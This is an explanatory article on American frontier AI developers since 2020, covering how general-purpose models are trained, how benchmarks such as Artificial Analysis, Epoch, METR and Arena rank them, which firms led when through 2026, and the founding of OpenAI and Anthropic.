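# Frontier AI developers in the United States and the contest to build general-purpose models since 2020

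## What a frontier AI developer is, and which American firms count

A frontier AI developer is a firm that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and analysis, without being built for any one of them. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX also train general-purpose models, and several start-ups have joined them since 2024.

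### How developers make a model and how people use it

Most of today's general-purpose models grew out of language models, which are programs that predict text. A developer first collects a very large body of writing, including web pages, books and computer code. The first and broadest stage of training is called pre-training. The model is given a passage and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and then its weights, the numbers that make it up, are adjusted very slightly to correct the prediction. Weights are also called parameters. After many billions of predictions, the model has learned much about grammar, facts and style, because these improve its predictions.

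After pre-training, a model does little more than continue a text. If given a question, it may respond with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. They then fix the weights and run the model to answer users, which is called inference. Training and inference both need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

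A guest-house owner who receives an angry email in French about a cold bedroom might paste it into a chatbot, ask what the guest wants, and request a polite reply in French offering a refund for one night. Nobody trained the model specifically to answer guest-house complaints. It learned French and the conventions of business letters in pre-training, and later training taught it to do what users ask. The model generates the reply on the developer's computers, a process called inference, and the conversation does not change its weights.

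She might never see a chatbot. The firm behind her booking software could add a "draft a reply" button that sends the email to the developer through an API, a paid connection to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Developers charge by the token. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A reply of 400 tokens, roughly 300 words, therefore costs under two cents, plus the charge for whatever the model writes while working out the answer. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, and anyone may download such an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware.

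### Why the contest dates from 2020

The design behind nearly all of these models came from Google. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, a network they built for translation. Earlier translation systems mostly relied on recurrent networks, which read a sentence in order, so the calculation for the tenth word had to wait for the ninth. A transformer handles all the words at once. For each word it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key to score how much each one matters, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In "the guest left the room because its radiator had failed", this lets "its" draw on "room". (When the model is predicting text, it may look only at earlier words.)

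Since the model can process each word without first finishing the one before it, many chips can share the work. The Google team beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, the standard translation score, and trained its record English-to-French model in three and a half days on eight chips. Google published the design, and competitors were free to build on it.

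Nobody yet knew whether a far larger transformer would repay its cost. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied measurements. They trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. For each they recorded the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell along a smooth curve:

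L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the compute used in training, assuming the developer divides it well between a bigger model and a longer run, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Similar formulas describe the effect of more parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and of more text, with an exponent of 0.095. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent, and the network's exact shape hardly mattered.

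Because the exponents are so small, lowering the loss by a tenth takes about eight times the compute, according to the compute formula. The curve could still be used to forecast the loss of larger models. A lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of this at the largest sizes they tried.

A few months later OpenAI built a model more than a hundred times larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3 that May. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that uses all its weights on every token. The team trained eight versions, from 125 million parameters upwards, to measure the effect of size alone. Researchers usually retrained a model for each task on thousands of labelled examples, but the team left GPT-3's weights unchanged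 and put an instruction in the prompt, sometimes with up to about a hundred worked examples. On a set of trivia questions it scored 64.3 per cent with only the instruction, 68.0 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with several. These scores matched or beat those of systems that other researchers had trained for such questions and that also had to answer from memory. The larger versions generally gained more from the examples. GPT-3 did badly on some tests, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

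OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had shown little of this ability to pick up a task from the prompt, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which records a discussion among experts, reports that the participants found it remarkable that size alone had produced it. Together, the two OpenAI results gave firms a case to put to investors or a parent company, because one model could serve many markets and its maker could roughly estimate beforehand how much a bigger training run would improve it. The same results also limited who could compete, because few organisations could pay for such runs or staff them. One participant in the discussion compared the work to a large particle accelerator experiment, with different teams for the computing infrastructure, the algorithms and the search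 for faults.

### From research papers to agents

Until late 2022, few people outside the field had used the largest models. Microsoft and Nvidia trained one of 530 billion parameters in 2021, Google trained one of 540 billion in 2022, and Meta offered researchers one of GPT-3's size. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 trained further for conversation, on a free website. Competitors followed, and by the end of 2023 Meta had released Llama, Anthropic had released Claude, Google had released Gemini, and xAI, which Musk had founded that year, had released Grok. A third phase began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In 2025 and 2026 the emphasis moved to agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser. An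 agent in the guest house would find the booking, issue the refund and send the letter. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Benaich (2026) describes agents doing valuable work in software and science, and cites an OpenAI study in which use grew fastest among people who are not programmers, including legal and sales staff. The phases overlap, since developers still begin with pre-training and the agents of 2026 are reasoning models with tools.

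### The firms

| Firm | Parent | Year founded | Model family | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None; the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it | 2015 | GPT | Public benefit corporation, privately held |
| Anthropic | None | 2021 | Claude | Public benefit corporation, on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, through Google | 2010 as DeepMind; merged with Google Brain in 2023 | Gemini | Part of a listed company |
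| Meta | None | 2004, as Facebook | Llama, then Muse from 2026 | Listed company |
| SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, then SpaceXAI) | SpaceX | 2023, as xAI | Grok | AI unit of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |
| Microsoft | None | 1975 | Phi, MAI | Listed company |
| Amazon | None | 1994 | Nova | Listed company |
| Newer labs, such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab | None | 2024 and 2025 | Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | Private start-ups |

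A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and has had a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, since October 2025. The nonprofit, now renamed, appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them. Anthropic's incorporation papers have stated a public benefit since 2021. The programmer Willison (2026) found that the early wording referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

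SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and in May Musk said he would dissolve it as a separate company, according to the Albanian-language report Mesazhi's *xAI riemërtohet në SpaceXAI me një logo të re*. The business took the name SpaceXAI in July. Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that Musk said on 4 October it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence". The models have been called Grok throughout.

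Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the world's first publicly traded frontier AI company. This is true only if the term is limited to firms whose main business is selling models. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been publicly traded for years, and SpaceX, which already owned Grok, sold $75 billion of shares in June.

Microsoft and Amazon are borderline cases. Both train general-purpose models, but they also sell access to other developers' models, including Claude, through their cloud services, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI Group when that company took its present form. Other rivals in the table are also each other's customers. In December 2026 OpenAI agreed to keep supplying its models to Grok Build, a coding tool that SpaceX owns, after announcing in August that it would stop (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut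 SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

Frontier development also takes place outside the United States. Chinese firms make the strongest open-weight models, but these trail the leading American model. In late October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46 on its general index and the American leader at 58.

### A line that moves

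The frontier is the best that anyone can do at a given moment, so it moves with every strong release. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020 and would be far behind it now. The American leader in that October ranking was Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic surpassed it on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI and Google had also released new flagships by 18 November. The tests become outdated almost as quickly. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because the leading models had saturated it. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at the frontier, with Claude Fable 5.2 first of 74 models in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

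A newcomer can reach the frontier because the basic method is public and money can buy much of the rest. xAI released its first Grok model the year it was founded. Meta launched its Muse models in April 2026, and by the third week of November one of them, Muse Wonder, ranked fourth in user votes on anonymous answers, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Such votes measure which answers people like, which is only part of capability.

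A firm can fall behind the frontier just by improving more slowly than its rivals. They keep multiplying the compute behind their models, and under the 2020 formula smaller increases bring little improvement. SpaceX seems to be slipping, although it released Grok 4.7 in September. In August Musk temporarily renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and in November the head of the AI division, Mike Nicolls, told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* summarises the New York Times reporting behind both details. A goading message from an owner is weak evidence by itself, but Nicolls's remark supports it. SpaceX did not lack chips. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis reportedly used less than half its capacity in 2025, when xAI still ran it, and SpaceX now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google.

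## How to tell whose models are ahead

A claim that one developer leads another needs a date and a measure. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 on its general index, five points above OpenAI's best model. Eight days later, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was level with Fable, although at launch it had scored no higher than OpenAI's previous model. Artificial Analysis had changed some of the tests in between. A careful comparison also separates models anyone can use from those only a few people can, weighs scores against costs, and checks the result on a measure built in another way.

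### What each measure captures

Developers often quote Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in their announcements. The version in use in November 2026 averages nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis describes the tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In AA-Briefcase, worth 15 per cent of the index, a model acts as an agent on 91 office assignments from four simulated business projects. It reads emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, has up to 500 steps and no internet connection, and hands in finished files. Other AI models grade the files, partly against a checklist and partly by choosing the better of two submissions. In FrontierCode 2.0, also worth 15 per cent, a model is asked to make 132 changes to open-source software and gets no marks for a change that fails any essential check.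 Another test has 3,000 factual questions, which the model can decline to answer, and wrong answers lose marks.

The index's value depends on this mixture of tests. A model that gains 20 points on one of the tests weighted at 15 per cent gains three points overall, which was the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in late November. The tests are mainly in English and in text, and Artificial Analysis measures speech and other languages separately. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade AA-Briefcase, which also tests those companies' models. Artificial Analysis uses all three to limit any bias towards a grader's own model family, but Meta and SpaceX have no grader.

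Epoch AI, a research institute, has tackled a different problem. Models often have few tests in common, because developers and researchers choose different ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from school examining. It gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch's software adjusts the capability and difficulty values together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible, so 60 per cent on a very hard test can count for more than 85 per cent on an easy one. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The method works well even when some results are missing, but it gives each model a single number,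 so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at office work can score about the same as one that is fair at both.

The two indexes can rank different models first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index in the summer of 2026 with 61, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. On Epoch's index, Sol came first, ahead of Fable 5 at 161 and Opus 5 at 159. The gaps are small on both indexes.

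METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, measures how long a task a model can finish. It pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks as agents, and METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the chance of success falls, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing work that takes a skilled person two hours. This does not mean that the model runs for two hours or is reliable at such work. In March 2025 METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The measure is useful for tracking progress over years but poor at separating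 close rivals, because METR has few very long tasks. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Its tasks are also mostly technical ones that a program can mark.

Arena, which began in 2023 as a university project called Chatbot Arena, leaves the judgement to users. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one before seeing the names. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess:

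chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

*New Gemini 2.5 Pro model achieves top-tier science and coding performance* (Buntz, 2025) reported that an update raised Google's model by 24 points to 1470, strengthening its hold on first place. By the formula, the new version would win about 53 votes in 100 against the old one. Arena's strength is that people bring their own requests, which no developer can study in advance. But voters cannot easily check facts or long programs, and many prefer long, well-laid-out, friendly answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* gives Arena rankings from 7 July 2026 that place OpenAI tenth for text and Google seventh, although OpenAI then had the strongest model outside Anthropic on the Intelligence Index. Fable 5 led in text, code and agent tasks, so Anthropic's lead that week did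 not depend on the choice of measure.

### Working through the scores of November 2026

Take 23 November 2026 as the date and the Intelligence Index as the measure. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* gave these results for five models, each at its highest-scoring setting:

| Model | Firm | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 | 41.5 |
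| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | $4.00 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 | $6.44 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | $7.76 | 32.8 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 | 14.6 |

Meta's larger Muse Wonder Full scored 50, with no cost listed. Grok is harder to place because Grok 4.6's score of 61 on 1 September, the same as Neon's, came from an older set of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 61 that day, then fell to 47 when Artificial Analysis changed the tests later that month, though the model had not changed. Grok 4.6 would probably have fallen too. On 4 September, after a first round of changes, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked SpaceX's lab fourth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

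Anthropic ranks first by score, followed by OpenAI, Google and Meta, but its model Fable is the most expensive and Astra is the cheapest. On these figures, someone willing to spend up to $7 a task would choose Astra, which scores higher, costs less and finishes sooner than Neon, Carbon and Muse Wonder. Fable scores three points higher than Astra but costs $22.54 more per task, which could be justified for a hard problem worth thousands of dollars but not for sorting invoices.

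Cost per task is a better guide than list price per token. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same list price, but Fable costs more than six times as much per task. Artificial Analysis recorded Fable generating 275 million tokens over the whole index, against a median of about 73 million for comparable models. Neon's tokens cost less than half as much as Astra's, but Neon costs more per task. Dollar figures are also comparable only within one version of the index. Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task in the summer, while Fable 5.2 costs almost ten times that on November's harder tests, even though its tokens are cheaper.

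Developers sell most of these models with several effort settings, which control how much a model works before answering. Fable 5.2 ranks above Astra at its two highest settings and below it at the third-highest. More effort does not always help. When the firm Vals AI ran a programming test on Claude Opus 5, the score rose from 76.7 per cent at the lowest setting to 89.8 at the middle one, then fell to about 88 at the two highest. Vals AI found that the highest settings tended to produce more complicated programs with more errors.

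The next step is to check who could use each model on the chosen date. In late October Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* had Gemini 4 Carbon first and Claude Opus 5.5 second, but Google was then offering Carbon only to selected users. If such models don't count, Anthropic led. In mid-June Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 60 while it was unavailable, which left Claude Opus 4.8, at 56, as the best model people could use. Anthropic also had stronger models that it did not release to the public, so outsiders could not rank them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an account of how testers handled the Fable launch, notes that Claude Mythos 5 had no independent evaluation for this reason. It also reports that Fable 5 passed some prompts, mostly on science, to the older Opus 4.8 as a safety measure, on about 8 per cent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index. Artificial Analysis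 counted the older model's answers, so Fable's score is a blend of two models. The score fairly represents what a customer would get, but it is a less fair measure of Fable itself.

A second measure complicates the November result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that the comparison was uneven. OpenAI ran Astra one setting below the top and Fable at the top, which inflates the difference in cost. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard left out nine on which an older model had stepped in. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* cites second place on both a separate index from Vals AI and Arena's new ranking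 of agents, which is based on more than 4,200 real sessions. Developers choose which results to publish, so such claims carry less weight than a full set of scores from one tester, but they are still hard to reconcile with a large lead for Anthropic. Fable probably has an advantage on the hardest work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, expects users to see no appreciable gain over the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

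### Who led when

No ranking covers the whole period. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is the best common measure for the early years. Arena's votes are available from 2023, and the Intelligence Index is the main guide from mid-2025. The table includes only models that the public could use. "Index" in the table means the Intelligence Index as it stood on that date, so scores in different rows are not comparable.

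| Period | Strongest public model | Measure behind the row | What points the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to early March 2023 | OpenAI: GPT-3 and its successors | MMLU: 43.9% for the original GPT-3 | Google's PaLM had 69.3% in April 2022, but Google kept it in-house |
| March 2023 to early March 2024 | OpenAI: GPT-4 | MMLU: 86.4%; Arena | Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra using 32 attempts per question; with the usual method it had 83.7% |
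| Late March 2024 | Anthropic: Claude 3 Opus | Arena | The lead was about two points, within the margin of error |
| April 2024 to January 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 | Arena; later, reasoning tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet led several coding tests; Google's trial models topped the votes at times |
| February to March 2025 | xAI: Grok 3 | Arena | xAI had no API for it, so outsiders could run few tests |
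| Late March to early July 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arena | METR measured a longer time horizon for OpenAI's o3 |
| July 2025 | xAI: Grok 4 | Index: 73, next 70 | Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed first on Arena |
| August to mid-November 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5 | Index; METR | Google and Anthropic were level or ahead on Arena for part of the autumn |
| Mid-November to early December 2025 | Google: Gemini 3 Pro | Index: 73 | Claude Opus 4.5 led a standard coding test, 80.9% to 76.2% |
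| December 2025 to January 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.2 | Index: 51, next 49 and 48 | Three firms were almost level |
| Early February 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 | Index: 53, next 51 | The lead lasted about two weeks |
| Late February 2026 into spring | Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Index: 57, next 53 | Seventh for coding on Arena |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Index: 60, Google 57 | Claude Opus 4.8 was about a point ahead by 7 June |
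| June to August 2026 | Anthropic: Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 | Index; Arena | GPT-5.6 Sol led Epoch's index in the summer |
| Early September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI level: Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | Index: 53 each | Fable led by five points on the earlier tests |
| Late October 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | Index: 58 | Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead, for selected users only |
| 9 November to early December 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | Index: 65, next 62 | OpenAI reports a lead on Agents' Last Exam |

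OpenAI had the best public model for almost four years, and no firm has led for nearly as long since. The lead changed fastest in the winter of 2025–26. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) describes three flagship launches in under a month, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red". The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* called the January result a three-way tie. In February Google led by four points at less than half its rivals' cost, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By 7 June, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) had Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Five successive leads began and ended between mid-November and that date, lasting a little under six weeks on average. In the roughly six months since then, Anthropic has been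 first or tied for first among public models in every index ranking in the table, though OpenAI drew level for part of September.

These lengths are rough because several leads were smaller than the likely error in the scores, and because a firm's lead among released models also depends on when it chooses to release them.

### Where measurement breaks down

A test stops distinguishing the leading models once they answer nearly every question correctly. The few questions they still miss are very hard or faulty, and a one-point difference may be luck. GPT-5.2 scored 100 per cent on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, in December 2025. The next month Artificial Analysis dropped that test and two others that leading models had largely mastered, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports, and the top score on its index fell from 73 to about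 50. Harder tests do not last much longer. The best score on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent when that tier opened in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 per cent.

Testers have to keep replacing tests, and each replacement can reorder the firms. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis's index at its launch in June, then 60, 62 and 50 as the company revised the index over three months. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Willison quoted Artificial Analysis's finding that the model trailed both Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis then added a harder test of work in a computer terminal and a new one of office automation, and Astra tied for first with Fable 5.1, five points ahead of Muse Spark. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial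 Analysis, 2026) puts Astra's cost at about 40 per cent of Fable's. Both rankings were right for the tests they used. Astra was better at the kinds of work that the new tests added, and whether that made it the better model depended on what the buyer wanted done.

Developers can also tailor a model to score well on a particular measure. On 5 April 2025 Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, was rated 1417 on Arena, second to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small print described the rated model as an experimental chat version. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version, and soon noticed that the Arena one wrote much longer, chattier answers full of emoji. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves, said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please voters, and tightened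 its rules. When Arena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

A group of researchers led by Cohere, a rival developer, later counted 27 private variants that Meta had tried on Arena before the release. Private testing can inflate a rating even if nobody tunes anything for voters. If all 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, and a firm that publishes only that one gains a lead by luck. Arena disputed parts of the group's analysis, but the same effect occurs in any ranking that lets a firm test many variants and publish only the best result.

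### The case for a two-firm race

In 2026 many observers came to see the contest as one between Anthropic and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in July that only one or two labs at a time had been at the frontier since late 2022. In August the forecasting firm FutureSearch found that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the Intelligence Index, with Google's best models about 15 points lower. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that it had still not been released and that Google's best model ranked tenth. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted "gemini who?" after Meta's new model passed all of Google's. The November costs also support the two-firm view, since only Fable and Astra remain competitive when score and price are considered together.

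Google's record is the best evidence against it. FutureSearch itself pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both taken first place on release. Google then rose from tenth place to third in eleven weeks, and Neon is one point behind Astra. Anyone who concluded in August that Google had a lasting weakness was mistaken, because its product was only late.

The evidence for Meta and xAI is weaker, because they have come within reach of the leaders but found it harder to stay there. Artificial Analysis counted six labs above 50 on its index in July, with xAI's Grok 4.5 at 54, and in September Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's best model at the time. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by a point even on the revised tests, but by late November Meta's best model was 12 points behind OpenAI's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between top models shrank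 during 2025, so cost and reliability mattered more. That description fit Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in late November 2026, when their best models were within four points of one another. xAI twice held first place on a major ranking in 2025, for about a month each time, and Meta came closest to the lead in the few days before Artificial Analysis changed its tests.

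## Starting an independent lab: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Only Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have held first place in the rankings since 2020. Google paid for its models with revenue from its advertising business, while the other three each started with a dozen people or fewer and no large company behind them. Anthropic and xAI both came out of disputes at OpenAI.

### OpenAI: $1 billion pledged, $133 million received

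On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, came from Google to direct research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments firm Stripe, became chief technology officer. The founding group also included seven other engineers and scientists. OpenAI promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world.

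OpenAI's founders argued that human-level AI might arrive with little warning, and that by then there should be a leading institution that would put everyone's interests before its own. Musk was particularly worried about Google's laboratory DeepMind. He told Sutskever in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published.

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk replied that he wanted a much larger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", proposed $1 billion, and offered to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI (2024) released his reply early in its legal fight with him. In the announcement, OpenAI named backers who had committed $1 billion, among them Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and YC Research, a Y Combinator offshoot. It said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of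 the money in the next few years. TechStory, a minor site citing tax filings, counted $133.2 million in donations by the end of 2021 and nothing from YC Research. OpenAI's own figures, under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, give about the same total.

Donations were enough to fund OpenAI for its first two years. The lab spent $7 million on its first 52 employees in 2016, and one founder, Wojciech Zaremba, turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join. The team released Gym, a free set of practice environments for reinforcement learning, worked on a robotic hand, and trained a program to play the video game Dota 2.

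The Dota project changed the founders' view of how much computing power they needed. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that big computer clusters mattered less. By June 2017 he was reporting that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown ten to a hundred times. In July he asked to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million a year to run. He estimated that Google's Brain team had about 100,000. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware could eventually produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat leading players at one-on-one Dota, and that night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's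 next step.

### Why Musk left

Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said publicly that Tesla's growing work on AI might create a conflict of interest, and that he would continue to donate and advise. Emails and notes that the two sides have since released show that they had fought over control of OpenAI.

According to OpenAI, everyone agreed in the summer of 2017 that the next step was a for-profit company. Musk registered one that September, a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. He wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the chief executive's job, and the others refused because they did not want one person to control the technology. He stopped his payments during the talks, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. In early February 2018 he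 forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", and commented that this was exactly right. OpenAI says he put its chances of success at zero when he left.

Musk alleged in a later lawsuit that he had insisted any new company must support the nonprofit's mission, while Brockman and Sutskever secretly planned to go commercial. His lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal and quoted a November 2017 entry in which Brockman wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

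OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) sets the lawyers' extracts beside longer passages, which weaken both accounts. The lawyers quoted Musk as wanting "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the call notes, the same sentence continues that it would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a company with a social purpose or an ordinary one. Musk had also told Altman in November 2015, before the launch, that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. It is hard to argue that he gave his money on the understanding that OpenAI would have no commercial arm.

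But in the November 2017 journal Brockman also wrote "the true answer is that we want him out", and predicted that Musk would be able to say, correctly, that the others had not been honest with him. OpenAI says that Musk was asking Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, that they never did, and that the entry records their worry about making a promise they might break. The journal partly supports this, since Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed. OpenAI admits that they considered removing Musk from the board. The journal is one man's private notes, and OpenAI chose which pages to publish. The trial did not settle the matter, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

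OpenAI's founders tried to fund it as a nonprofit, and in January 2018 they discussed selling $10 billion of digital tokens to the public, which Musk first backed and then opposed. Altman testified that OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog of the trial. Musk was right that donations would not be enough, but wrong that OpenAI was bound to fail. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times what donors gave the nonprofit in its first six years.

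In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a charter that defined its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI said that this would need substantial resources and warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Unusually, it also promised to stop competing and help if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first.

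### Anthropic and the split of 2020

GPT-3 made OpenAI the leader in June 2020, but many of the people most responsible for the model had left by the end of the year. Kaplan and McCandlish, the first two names on the 2020 scaling-laws paper, went to Anthropic, as did Brown and Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, led the group. His sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, also left, along with Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, and Jack Clark, a former technology journalist. The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* dates their departure to December 2020 and the new company's launch to four weeks later. Anthropic was incorporated on 26 January 2021, though some accounts date its founding to May 2021, when the founders announced it.

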